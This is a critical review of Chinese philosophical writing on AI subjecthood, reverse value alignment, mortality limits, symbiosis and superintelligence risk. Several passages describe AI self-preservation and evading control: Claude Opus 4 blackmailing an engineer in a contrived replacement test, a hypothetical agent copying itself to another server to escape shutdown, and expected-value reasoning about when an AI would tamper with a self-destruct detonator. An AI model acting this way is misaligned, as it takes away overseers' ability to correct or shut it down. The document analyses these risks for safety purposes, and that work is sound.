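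### Reverse value alignment

Sun and Wang use the term "reverse value alignment" for a three-stage process in which people start adjusting their values to AI. They compare it to Hegel's story of the master and the servant, in which the master relies on the servant's work until he can't manage without it.

1. **Deception.** A model learns to give answers that pass its tests, and its developers conclude that it shares their values. Companies make this worse by selling untested products as ethical.
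2. **Surrender of authority.** People come to depend on the model and adapt to it. They phrase their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in whatever way works best with the machine.
3. **Reverse colonisation.** Ways of thinking that resemble the machine's take priority, and anything that nobody can calculate moves to the margins.

In one hypothetical case, a school buys an AI system to mark essays. The supplier adjusts it until its marks agree with the teachers', which isn't hard because the test sample contains few unusual essays. A year later, the teachers check their own marks against the system's and change them when the two differ. After five years, pupils write the kind of essay the system marks highly, and a new teacher who gives top marks to a strange, funny essay has to justify herself.

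The system in this example had no goal of changing anyone's taste, and Sun and Wang say that AI does not have to initiate the process. This makes their account similar to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that people lose their own standards as well as their influence. Sun and Wang think the process is still hard to see and could become irreversible after the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

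Sun and Wang's evidence for these claims is uneven. In discussing deception, they cite a study that found no significant difference between people's moral attitudes to deception by AI and by humans. The study measured people's attitudes and doesn't show that any model deceives. They also open the article with a better-known study from February 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues, in which models given extra training on computer code with security holes then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Sun and Wang overstate this result when they call it an all-round "moral collapse", because the models misbehaved only some of the time and the effect went away when the training examples presented the bad code as material for a security class. *Emergent Misalignment* does support their point that alignment is fragile, but it is not evidence that values pass from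 AI to people, since people retrained the models.

For the two later stages, they rely on philosophers such as Hegel and Bruno Latour and offer no measurements. Researchers could collect some, for example by having the same teachers mark the same essays before the system is introduced and again a year later.

### Equal in idea, quasi-subject in fact

Sun and Wang propose a "dual-subject" structure, in which humans and AI recognise and respect each other. They say this equality can exist only at the level of ideas, and accept that in reality AI is still a quasi-subject. They want people to change their attitude now because they expect AI to become more independent. They describe alignment as a kind of genetic engineering for future AI.

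They suggest that testers give humans and AI both cooperative tasks and potential conflicts, and observe whether their intentions stay consistent. They also suggest that society include AI in the chain of responsibility, as a member that people can supervise, restrict or even punish, so that there are fewer harms for which nobody is responsible.

It is unclear how the law could punish an AI system itself. Its owner would pay any fine and would lose a product if the model were deleted. If a school's marking system treats a pupil unfairly and the law punishes the system, the supplier can use it as a scapegoat, which is what Marxist critics of AI subjecthood warn about.

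The term "quasi-subject" is an attractive compromise because it lets authors say that AI decides and acts without giving it rights. But it doesn't specify which features of a subject AI has. A fuller account might resemble company law, under which a company can own property and go to court but can't vote or marry. Sun and Wang provide no comparable list for AI. Authors also apply the term to very different machines. *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia, 2025) applies it to future machines with bodies and values of their own, which would be much more dangerous than a chatbot.

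### Bodies and life spans

Sun and Wang believe that a model gets only a flat version of human values from text and rewards, because people learn theirs through all their senses. They therefore propose giving AI a body, so that it can also learn from movement, voices and facial expressions. In the experiment they cite, language models help robots complete real-world tasks. But being good at a physical task is different from caring about people, and even someone who reads others' movements and expressions well may not care about them.

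Their most unusual proposal is to make AI mortal. They argue that human values grew out of fragile, finite lives, which gave people reasons to seek some things and avoid others, whereas designers project onto AI their own wish for unlimited life and ability. They acknowledge that today's models don't last as long as people do, but they still want to build four limits into each system.

| Limit | What it restricts | Means that Sun and Wang suggest |
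|---|---|---|
| Time | how long a system stays in use | a decay function that lowers its performance until it stops working |
| Capability | what it can understand and do | deliberate decline, inspired by models that get worse after release |
| Resources | computing power and data | caps on model size, computing power and the use of data |
| Influence | its reach in society | impact assessments and early warnings |

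A decay function makes a quantity shrink over time. Sun and Wang say that it could act on a model's parameters, its computing resources or the weight of its decisions, but they give no formula. The following example, with invented numbers, is not theirs. A town council lets an AI agent spend up to £64,000 a month without asking anyone. The council halves this limit every six months and retires the agent when the limit falls below £5,000. After *t* months, the limit is

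£64,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/6)

The limit falls to £32,000 after six months, £16,000 after a year and £8,000 after 18 months. Just after month 22 it drops below £5,000, and the agent's career ends.

The council's bank can enforce this limit whatever the agent does. Decay inside the model is less secure, because a copy might run without the timer. Decay can also do harm even when it works as intended, since a diagnostic system that gets slightly worse every month will misdiagnose patients before it stops.

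The evidence for deliberate decline is thin. Sun and Wang mention that OpenAI's o1 model did not consistently outperform the older GPT-4 on some tasks, and that some users and researchers suspected a deliberate strategy. Even if they were right, a comparison between two models does not show that either got worse over time.

### Equal standing and an expiry date

Giving AI an expiry date conflicts with treating it as an equal. Sun and Wang could reply that mortality makes AI more like humans, but people do not choose when their equals will die in order to keep them manageable. If the equality is only an idea, this conflict disappears, but it is then unclear what the equality is supposed to achieve.

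Other Chinese authors give more weight to the machine's side of the relationship. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) covers future AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and treats it as alive. It says such an AI should protect its own existence as long as it does not endanger others, unless it breaks the law and a legal decision goes against it. Humans should not threaten the survival of such AI as a group for their own benefit, except when there is an extreme risk to human existence. A date that applies regardless of what the system has done would be hard to reconcile with these principles.

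Term limits might be a solution. A president is the equal of other citizens but still leaves office on a fixed date, because the limit applies to the president's power, not the president's life. The council's shrinking budget and caps on resources and influence also limit only power, unlike deliberately damaging an equal's mind.

An expiry date could also encourage the behaviour that Sun and Wang want to prevent. They say that an Anthropic report of April 2025 showed a continuing increase in self-preservation by AI, including a case in which AI threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced. They cite a document called "Extreme Model Behavior Testing Framework", but searches for its title in English and Chinese, and for its file name, found no such document. It may still exist, but it is the only support for the claim of a continuing increase.

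The threat closely resembles one made in a real test of Claude Opus 4, whose safety report Anthropic (2025) published in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company placed the model in a fictional firm and let it learn from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Quartz noted that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and that the company said such behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances. In a follow-up study, *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic reported that it had not seen this kind of behaviour in real deployments, although the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. One contrived test cannot show that self-preservation is increasing, but it does show that the prospect of replacement set off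 the blackmail. If AI systems had expiry dates, every system would face that prospect from its first day at work.

How much this matters depends on the system's goal. The landlord's agent from the discussion of Marxism forecasts how many repair complaints will be open in 30 days. Tenants file 20 a day. With the same invented odds as before, an average of 60 would be open if the agent copied itself to another server. Suppose the agent now has an expiry date and makes a new forecast every morning.

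- With 40 days left, it will still be working when the 30 days are over. If it accepts the date, it expects no open complaints, so it stays.
- With 26 days left, nobody will close complaints during the last four days. If it accepts the date, it expects 4 × 20 = 80 open complaints. That is more than 60, so it copies itself.

The agent behaves perfectly until less than a month before the end, and by then its good record has probably reassured everyone. The problem is that its goal extends beyond its expiry date. If the landlord had asked only for few open complaints on 30 June and set the expiry date for 1 July, the agent would have had no reason to escape shutdown. Limiting how far ahead a system's goals reach may therefore improve safety more than limiting how long it runs.

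### Whether recognition would make AI safer

Sun and Wang cite Cui Zhongliang's warning that AI will escape human control if people deny it ethical standing, but they offer no experimental evidence for it.

Recognition could well matter to a system that wanted it. A minority that gains the right to vote has less reason to revolt, and an AI that expected fair treatment might have less reason to hide what it was doing. But the landlord's agent has no interest in its status, and recognizing it as an equal would not change either of the numbers it compares.

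Treating AI as a second subject might also change how people behave. Someone who thinks of AI as another party with its own aims may watch it more closely than someone who thinks of it as a tool, and Sun and Wang expect that reverse alignment would at least become easier to see. But an engineer who calls the system an agent can be just as watchful without treating it as an equal. And in an emergency, an operator who regards the system as an equal may hesitate to switch it off.

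Luo and Li (2026), writing in the same journal a month later, propose an ethics of responsibility that goes beyond human-centredness without treating AI as a second subject. They regard AI as a technological intermediary with moral implications, and they still aim for AI that people can control.

Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, go further than Sun and Wang by arguing that a self-aware AI would have real moral standing. They think such an AI is possible because they accept functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On this theory, a computer would be in pain if it had a state that played the role pain plays in a brain.

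Wang and Ma base moral standing on John Searle's theory of social facts, which holds that some things are true because people declare them to be, as when a piece of paper counts as money. They say that humans got their moral standing by declaring that they had it, and that an AI with self-awareness and independent judgement could do the same. But Searle's theory also requires collective intentionality, roughly that people accept the status together, and Wang and Ma list this requirement without using it. A man who declares himself king does not become king unless other people accept him as one. An AI's declaration would likewise depend on human acceptance, unless AI systems became so numerous or powerful that they could do without it.

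### Living with several kinds of intelligence

Wang and Ma expect one of two societies to form once AI surpasses humans. A "homo-intelligence" society has room for only one kind of advanced intelligence, and each new kind destroys the one before it. In a "hetero-intelligence" society, several kinds live together and benefit from one another. Wang and Ma list nine possible kinds of inhabitants, including genetically enhanced people, cyborgs, robots, swarms and beings that exist only in virtual worlds.

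They take loss of control seriously, and mention that humans could end up as a source of nourishment for superintelligent AI, as in *The Matrix*. They recommend legislation, ethics committees like those in medicine, and giving AI a sense of compassion. They also want people to abandon the principle that AI may only obey humans.

They don't explain why a superintelligent AI would choose the second society. They borrow from game theory the distinction between zero-sum games, in which one side gains what the other loses, and positive-sum games, in which both can gain. But even when both sides can gain, cooperation may not be the best choice for the stronger one. For example, farmers and horses both benefited from working together until farmers replaced the horses with tractors.

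Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, gives a fuller account of how coexistence might work. He begins with Daniel Dennett's story about a robot that must fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the trolley with the battery, but the bomb is on the same trolley. A second robot works out the consequences of its actions in advance, including whether the colour of the room will change, and is still doing so when the bomb explodes. A third tries to separate the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones and also runs out of time.

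People rarely get stuck like this, Xia thinks, because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them and most do not. On this view, a machine that understood human values would need a fragile body that it had to keep going. It would then develop values of its own, which might be hostile. This is a problem for Sun and Wang, who hope that a finite life will bring AI closer to human values. If Xia is right, fragility also gives a machine an interest in its own survival, which makes loss of control more likely.

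Xia's answer is "value symbiosis", which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Under mutual benefit, each side does well when the other does. Ecologists have found that two species competing for the same niche may not both survive, so Xia would give humans and machines separate niches. Machines could live in deserts and do the bricklaying and sweeping, while people write poems and do philosophy. People would also keep producing the electricity, and no machine should have more general abilities than humans. Mutual recognition is for conflicts that are not about resources, such as religious wars. It requires machines that can empathise and share enough of a world with people for each side to understand what the other values.

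Much of this is human control described in other terms. People would have power over machines that depend on human-run power stations, just as some Marxists see maintenance work as giving people power over machines. Automation would weaken both forms of control. The division of labour is also hard to maintain, because AI already writes poems and firms under competitive pressure would not restrict it to sweeping floors.

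Xia thinks alignment and symbiosis apply to different machines. Limited AI needs alignment because it is not intelligent enough to grasp what people mean, while superintelligence needs symbiosis because it understands them fully and has its own aims. But Claude Opus 4, which had neither a body nor superintelligence, still recognized that an affair could be used as leverage. Xia also describes an "innovation-risk spiral" in which solving the alignment problem requires superintelligence, which creates the problem of coexistence, and solving that may create new risks, such as the degeneration of humans. He writes that people can stop innovating or continue, but they must accept the consequences.

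The language of symbiosis has spread beyond philosophy. In *A Symbiotic-based Framework for AI Safety Governance*, Li, Zhang and Su (2025) criticise safety research for relying on one-way control. Their article appeared in an information-security journal, and the first author works for the state oil company Sinopec.

### Zeng Yi on extinction and co-alignment

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who helped draft the symbiosis principles, does not think today's AI is a subject of any kind. Giving his personal view at the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023, he described current systems as information-processing tools without real understanding (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He found it misleading that chatbots write "I think", because there is no "I" in them.

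Although he considered AI a mere tool, he also told the Council that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, AI could exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what life and death are. In the long term, he warned that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one may take decades. He called for adequate human control of all AI-enabled weapons and said humans should always make the final decision about nuclear weapons.

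Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, try to supply the missing reason. Part of their plan is external oversight, in which automated methods look for and correct misaligned values, and humans keep the final decision. For the internal part, they want AI to develop a sense of self, learn to distinguish itself from others, and then come to understand and share what others feel. They compare this to teaching a child and say it has to start while AI is still controllable.

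They borrow from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming to explain why current methods fall short. Before training, AI contains neither good nor evil, and after training on human data it contains both. Human feedback is supposed to teach it the difference, but they think a system without a self cannot really understand it.

Zeng and colleagues recognise that this could backfire, because an AI that is better at understanding what people think is also better at deceiving them. This is one reason they keep the external oversight. They cite early experiments in which agents with a form of empathy put others' interests ahead of their own in dilemmas. Those agents are far from superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues do not guarantee that a superintelligence will live in harmony with humans. Zeng was no more confident in April 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026),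 a memo from the American research institute MIRI, quotes him as saying on a panel that month that there is no practical way yet to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk.

Zeng and colleagues think co-alignment will also require people to revise their values together with a superintelligence, which they expect to move beyond conventional human values and ask for rights such as privacy and dignity. In the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng says changing human values is harder than aligning AI because human minds evolve slowly.

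An observer may find it difficult to tell this apart from reverse value alignment, because in both cases people's values move towards the machine's. The difference is whether they had good reasons to change. Zeng and colleagues rely on the final human decision as a safeguard, but teachers who have come to judge work as the marking system does will approve its marks. The school would do better to keep a few teachers who never see the system's marks.

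## Zhao Tingyang on self-aware AI as a danger to humanity

Zhao Tingyang 赵汀阳, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that an AI that became a full subject would be more dangerous than any creature on earth, including humans. Sun and Wang, by contrast, would welcome AI as a second subject. Zhao made his name in political philosophy with a modern version of *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese idea of the world as a single political whole.

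Zhao's view of AI changed over several years. The Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop* reports that he told a Peking University workshop in December 2017 that AI's most dangerous threat was that people could turn it into a weapon. In 2018 he published a long essay on superintelligence, which Ding summarised for English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*. The essay covers four nearer-term worries (a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons) and treats superintelligence as a risk to human existence. Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, then asked what would make such a machine dangerous. He published a short book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2022. His chapter in a Chinese collection from the Berggruen Institute, *The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be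 a Dangerous Gamble*, sets out the reasoning step by step.

### Why ability is not the danger

Zhao's central claim is that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. Machines have always been better than people at something, which is why people build them. AlphaGo Zero can beat any human at Go, but it is not a threat to people, and neither are self-driving cars or AI doctors. In Zhao's view, people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it becomes. A being with self-awareness and free will can want anything, including every kind of evil. Humans are such beings, and a machine with the same freedom and greater power would be a mortal threat to them.

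In his 2019 article, quoted in Qin Zizhong's 秦子忠 *人工智能的心智及其限度* (2022), Zhao uses "self-consciousness" to mean two abilities. The first is that consciousness can express everything, so anything can become an object of thought. The second is that it can think about itself, which lets it examine the rules of its own thinking and discover their limits. For example, a spreadsheet applies a tax rule to every row, while the accountant using it can also ask whether the rule is fair or propose a different one.

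Zhao links both abilities to language. A natural language can describe itself, as when people write a dictionary or grammar of Chinese in Chinese.

1. Today's AI is a Turing machine, a device that follows preset rules step by step. It cannot reflect on those rules.
2. A machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules.
3. If it also invented a general language equal in capacity to human language, it could reinterpret and rebuild every program it contained, including the ones people had written to restrain it.
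4. It would have interests of its own, and would rewrite its programs and society's norms to serve them.

In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou explains that the book's "myth" is the rise of self-aware AI and its "elegy" is for the humans whose subjectivity that AI disrupts. Zhao says that even under a benevolent superintelligence, people would go on living but would no longer be in charge of their own existence, and he asks why anyone would want to create such a ruler.

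Zhao partly blames human *zhutixing* for this danger, although his position sounds like the Marxist defence of it. He argues that modern philosophy taught people they could define themselves without regard to God, nature or history. In his view, people who are free to choose what to be will choose the version with the greatest powers, which leads to gene editing and AI. Medieval scholars studied the creation to understand God but ended up putting humans at the centre instead. Zhao thinks modern humans may displace themselves in the same way.

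### The upgrade of existence

Zhao distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing does, from an upgrade of existence, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection at what they do without becoming anything higher. Zhao therefore doubts that more computing power will produce a self-aware machine by itself. He thinks it more likely that scientists would have to build in the capacity for reflection. Yang Qingfeng, who sees superintelligence as more than a tool, also writes of an "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级).

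He supports this with an analogy from logic. A mathematical system derives theorems from its axioms but does not produce statements about itself unprompted. According to Zhao, the logician Kurt Gödel had to force self-reference on it in his 1931 proof. But Gödel added nothing to arithmetic, which was already rich enough for self-reference. He gave every formula a code number, so that ordinary statements about numbers could be read as statements about formulas. Similarly, a programmer can write a program that prints its own code and computes with it. This suggests that a system's ability to represent itself can come with general expressive power, without anyone planning it, though none of this amounts to self-consciousness.

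Some of Zhao's other reasons for calm now look weak. He expected that a Turing machine asked for the last decimal of pi would keep calculating forever, whereas a person would drop the question. Today's chatbots answer that pi has no last decimal. He also wrote that AI could not invent new rules, and that if it ever answered a question like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, this would be computation and not thought. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A defender of Zhao can correctly say that a proof follows the accepted rules of mathematics. Still, Zhao concluded that humans were safe "for the time being" partly because machines lacked creativity, and that reason is now weaker.

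### Why he would not teach AI human values

Zhao thinks AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility is based on them. Zeng and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, since they hope a machine that shares human feelings will protect people. Zhao has three objections to such projects.

People disagree about values, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose everyone who held another. A machine with emotions and values would also add to the quarrels people already have. A self-aware superintelligence would put its own interests first, so it would treat an ethical code that served only humans as a virus and delete it.

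The last objection assumes that the machine already has interests and that the code is added on top of them. If caring about people were among the machine's own interests, it would have a reason to keep the code. A doctor who loves her patients would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about them, even if it gave her more free time. So whether Zhao is right depends on how far the values are part of the machine's own interests, and he is right to worry about rules that a company adds at the end.

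If a superintelligence does emerge, Zhao hopes it will have no desires or values. He compares such a mind to Buddha nature, and to the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi's remark "I have lost myself". In the novel *Journey to the West*, the Monkey King rampages through heaven, and the gods still consider him dangerous after he is locked under a mountain. He stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha.

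Useful AI systems have to favour some outcomes over others. Nobody would pay for a machine with no preferences, because it would have no reason to mend a leaking roof. The landlord's AI agent in the discussion of Marxism had no anger, pride or ambition. It copied itself to another server only because it preferred to have fewer open complaints.

### Evading correction without self-consciousness

The same agent is a counterexample to Zhao's central claim, because it avoids a shutdown without ever asking whether complaints are worth counting. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a similar general worry that an AI with superhuman capacities, conscious or not, could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity.

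Qin's paper supports this objection, though Qin, who teaches in a school of Marxism at Hainan University, largely accepts Zhao's definition. He complains that Zhao shows neither how a machine would acquire self-consciousness nor how anyone could test for it, and he proposes a test of his own. A robot forest ranger chooses between actions, each with a score for the task and a score for damage to itself. One action earns 10 points for the task but destroys the robot's program, which costs 10. A robot that always picks this one has no self-consciousness. Later it has to choose between two actions with the same total:

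- 8 points for the task, minus 3 for damaged hardware
- 5 points for the task and no damage

Qin says that if the robot has learned by itself to pick the second, it shows awareness of its own value, at least functionally. The full test would compare its choices with those of ordinary people.

A programmer could get the same choice with one line of code that breaks ties in favour of less damage, so the test can't detect the kind of reflection Zhao has in mind. It does detect self-protection, which is what matters to an engineer who may need to switch the robot off. A robot could learn to protect itself long before it could invent a language or question its own rules.

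Zhao could answer that a machine which cannot revise its rules will always lose to people who can. The landlord's engineers might cut off payment for the rented server or change the passwords, and an agent with a fixed list of tricks would be stuck. This reply probably works against narrow systems. It works less well against an agent that draws up new plans from general knowledge of computers and people, because fixed rules can still generate new plans. The rules of chess are also fixed, yet people can no longer beat the best chess programs.

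A better reply is to read "self-consciousness" more modestly. An agent that plans around its own shutdown must represent itself as one of the things in the world, which is a small part of Zhao's second ability. On this reading, he was right that danger begins with self-representation. But because self-representation comes in degrees, he would have to give up the claim that a machine is harmless until it crosses a line, and people would need to start worrying much earlier than he suggests.

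Zhao's claim that AI endangers humanity only if it becomes self-aware could do harm if someone is sure that it never will. Zhai (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, argues that consciousness depends on subjective experience and a biological brain, and that AI is a "tool extension" of human abilities. Zhai may well be right, but anyone who combined that conclusion with Zhao's premise would have no reason to check which passwords the landlord's AI agent holds. Like Zhao, Zeng Yi said in a February 2026 interview in China Daily that superintelligence would develop autonomous consciousness, but he avoids this problem because his warnings of extinction also cover AI that lacks it.

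### Energy and a self-destruct program

Zhao's first safety condition is practically unlimited energy, from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that humans and AI need not compete for it. But Zhao also says that some goods, including power over others, are valuable only because few people have them. Even with unlimited energy, humans and AI could therefore still compete over which of them can switch off the other.

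The second condition is a self-destruct program that the machine cannot delete. Any attempt by the AI to modify or delete its programming, or to tamper with the self-destruct program itself, would trigger it. Zhao calls it a "Gödelian Program Detonator". Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. He constructed a statement that amounts to "These axioms do not prove this statement." If the axioms proved it, they would prove something false. Zhao hopes for a detonator that a machine could not resolve from the inside, just as the axioms cannot settle that statement.

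But a machine can delete a program without proving anything about it, as long as it has permission to change the file or can get that permission. It doesn't have to tamper with itself either. The landlord's agent escapes by making a copy, which leaves its original program unchanged. A more capable system might write a successor without a detonator. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, to argue that limits of this kind also apply to a system meant to contain an AI.

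Zhao calls the detonator a philosophical fancy and admits that a self-reflecting AI might crack it. There is still something to say for it. Engineers could keep the trigger on separate hardware that the AI cannot write to, and make copying a trigger too. And a detonator can deter without being perfect. Suppose that a self-aware AI values its present position at 70, freedom from restraint at 100 and destruction at 0. If *p* is its chance of disarming the detonator, tampering is worth 100*p*, so it leaves the device alone as long as

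100*p* < 70, or *p* < 0.7

With these invented numbers, a detonator that works only half the time is good enough. It stops being good enough if the AI becomes capable enough to push *p* above 0.7, or if people announce that they will replace the AI. After such an announcement, the AI's present position is worth almost nothing to it, so even a 1% chance looks attractive.

Zhao adds that the detonator could itself be dangerous. A disturbed AI might set out to destroy itself after people had come to rely on it completely, throwing civilisation back to a pre-modern state. He concludes that the only sure method is to prohibit AI that is both all-powerful and capable of self-reflection. This is more radical than the detonator but easier to defend, because it does not depend on people outwitting the AI, although the ban would have to bind every laboratory in the world.

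### Tianxia as a way to enforce limits

Zhao derives the ban from *shengsheng* (生生), roughly "flourishing and vitality", an idea in the *Book of Changes*. The inventions recorded in that text, such as nets, ploughs and boats, helped people survive. Zhao infers that nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation. He argues that ethics alone can't enforce this once capital, technology and power have combined, so the world needs a constitution and a political system strong enough to uphold it.

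He builds the *tianxia* system on three principles.

- **Internalisation:** the whole world becomes one political unit, so that no country can treat another as an outsider who bears the costs.
- **Relational rationality:** reducing the harm that parties do one another comes before increasing what each of them gains.
- **Confucian improvement:** one person's gain must come with a gain for everybody. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, so a policy that made one country richer and left its neighbour as poor as before would pass. It would fail Zhao's test.

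Zhao argues that individually rational choices do not add up to a rational choice for humanity. He cites the prisoner's dilemma, which fits an AI race well. In this version, the payoffs are invented, and the first number in each pair is country A's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If a world authority fined every racer 2 points, racing would give A only 2 when B holds back and −1 when B races, so A would do better to hold back in either case.

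Zhao does not explain how rival states would come to accept such an authority. Each would prefer that the other submit first, which is the same dilemma. He also fears a ruling class that hoards advanced technology and uses it to keep its position forever, and such a class would be tempted to seize control of a world government that could halt AI research anywhere.

A less demanding route may be to change the payoffs that the governments expect. If both believed that the winner of the race would lose control of its own machine, the 4 in the table might become −10, and each would hold back out of self-interest, without any fine. But Zhao's version of the danger may not be the best one for them to share, because a government that expects trouble only from self-conscious machines will keep racing as long as its scientists say that the machines are not conscious.

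### Readers in China and abroad

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed along the 2018 essay. Ding then gave it a whole issue of a newsletter of translations from Chinese. A political philosophy professor told Ding that Zhao was "very influential and insightful". The newsletter's title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, a fair comparison on politics. Bostrom (2018), in *弱势世界假设*, the Chinese version of a paper on the "vulnerable world", also argues that dangerous technology creates a need for stronger global governance, along with preventive policing. But Bostrom fears superintelligence because of its capability and goals, and his argument does not require a conscious machine.

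In a review, Zhou recommends the book as evidence that Chinese philosophy has something to contribute on AI, which some people had doubted. Zhao's alarm also fits poorly with the claim, made in Noema, that such risks have caused much less panic in China than in the West.

In China, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* lists the 2019 article on its "Most Cited" page. But Zhao's reputation there does not depend on his work on AI. In *超越存在与存在的高贵化*, Sun Xiangchen 孙向晨 stages an imaginary conversation between Zhao and the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas about being, freedom and other people.

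Han Shuifa 韩水法 is less pessimistic than Zhao about superintelligence. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019), Han accepts that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate people. But he argues for an optimistic humanism, because people improve their own intellect as they invent and upgrade AI, and must now consciously promote their own evolution. Zhao considers remaking human nature in this way part of the same gamble.

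Qin is cautiously optimistic for a different reason. He thinks millions of years of evolution have made humans too complex for any formal system to match as a whole, though AI can surpass them in single fields. He recommends moderate intervention in AI's development. He too appeals to Gödel's theorem, but to argue that humans will stay ahead. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, however, and a machine does not need to prove every truth of arithmetic to get past its safeguards.

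## Yang Qingfeng on superintelligence as more than a tool

Yang Qingfeng 杨庆峰, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology at Fudan University, borrows the phrase "upgrade of existence" from Zhao but thinks it is too weak to describe superintelligence. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) argues that a superintelligence would be a new agent and a new "Other", and that even an improved concept of a tool cannot describe it.

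The 16-page article appeared in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences journal that covers the humanities and social sciences. Scholars generally regard it as China's most prestigious journal of its kind, and publication there brings Yang's conclusions to people who don't read journals on the philosophy of technology. The academy's web portal reprinted the article in January 2026 in a column called "Chinese School". In April 2025, seven months before the article appeared, Yang had led a team that published *ASI: Minority Report* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), in which they conceded that few people shared their view of superintelligence as a real and approaching problem.

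### The continuity thesis

Yang criticizes what he calls the continuity thesis (连续论), the view that AI develops by degrees from narrow AI (which does one kind of task) to general AI (which can do any intellectual task a person can) to superintelligence (which surpasses people). He quotes a comparison with a ladder that has programmable computers on the first rung, machine learning on the third, deep learning on the fourth and models trained to follow instructions on the sixth. On this view, whatever is on the top rung will be a better tool than what is on the rung below.

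In *放心与放大*, a booklet on AI ethics, Yang and Li Kaiyang (2026) warn that people who see superintelligence as just a more powerful tool underestimate the risk, because they mistake a change in the relationship between people and machines for a change in the machine's settings. If superintelligence were just a more powerful tool, the rules that work for a spam filter would only need tightening as AI improved.

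Yang also finds a confusion in the popular statement, which he attributes to the computer scientist Li Fei-Fei and others, that AI merely assists humans. He points out that this statement expresses how things ought to be, so it doesn't show that AI in fact only assists humans.

Yang compares the real history of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and the technical break to bubbles bursting in boiling water. The second comparison partly supports his opponents, because water heats gradually and still boils, so a believer in continuity can accept that gradual progress leads to sudden changes. For control, the important question is whether the old methods stop working after some point.

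A later report from Yang's team, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), illustrates such a point with a story from the ancient philosopher Han Feizi. The physician Bian Que tells a duke that he has a disease in the skin, but the duke feels fine and sends him away. Ten days later the disease is in the flesh, and after another ten it is in the stomach. Hot compresses would have cured the first stage, needles the second and medicine the third. On his next visit, Bian Que takes one look at the duke and leaves, because the disease has reached the marrow and nothing will help.

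Yang and colleagues want regulators to consider how far a risk has advanced as well as how serious it is. They recommend ethical guidance for risks at the skin stage, compulsory measures for the flesh, stricter institutions for the stomach and the law for the marrow. The law is an odd choice for the last stage, since in the story a disease that reaches the marrow can no longer be treated.

### Four kinds of tool

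Yang distinguishes four things that people mean when they call AI a tool. He objects that all four put humans at the centre, and he expects the definition of AI as a tool to collapse completely once machines interact with the real world. He does not explain where each one fails, but his other arguments suggest the answers in the right-hand column.

| Sense of "tool" | What it covers | Where it fails |
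|---|---|---|
| Tool without intelligence | something like a hammer, which cannot start an interaction with its user | when the machine answers questions and acts on its surroundings |
| Assistive tool | help with decisions and tasks that has little effect on the people themselves | when people change their habits of judgement to suit the machine, or lose their jobs to it |
| Enhancing tool | stronger reasoning, memory, search and translation | when the user's own abilities wither, or the machine knows things that no user could |
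| Tool that affects civilisation | technology so important that leaders need an ethics for using it | when the leaders are no longer the only ones deciding |

The first three senses already fit some systems badly. But a thing can change its users and still be a tool. Television changed how families spend their evenings and printing changed civilisation, though neither technology makes decisions. Only the failure in the last row requires the system to be an agent.

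The tool view does not always make people complacent, either. In *关于人工智能技术的另一种哲学解读* (2023), Dai Maotang and Zhao Hongmei call AI a tool with unmatched advantages and think that its overall intelligence logically cannot exceed that of humans. Yet they also think that its nature as a tool could lead to alienation, and fear that people could lose their future by relying on it.

### Three ruptures

Yang sorts the cracks in the rock into three ruptures.

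1. **Technical:** AI changes from a tool into an agent.
2. **Philosophical:** a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge, meaning one who knows things.
3. **Ontological:** superintelligence changes what it is to exist as a human being, and could end human existence.

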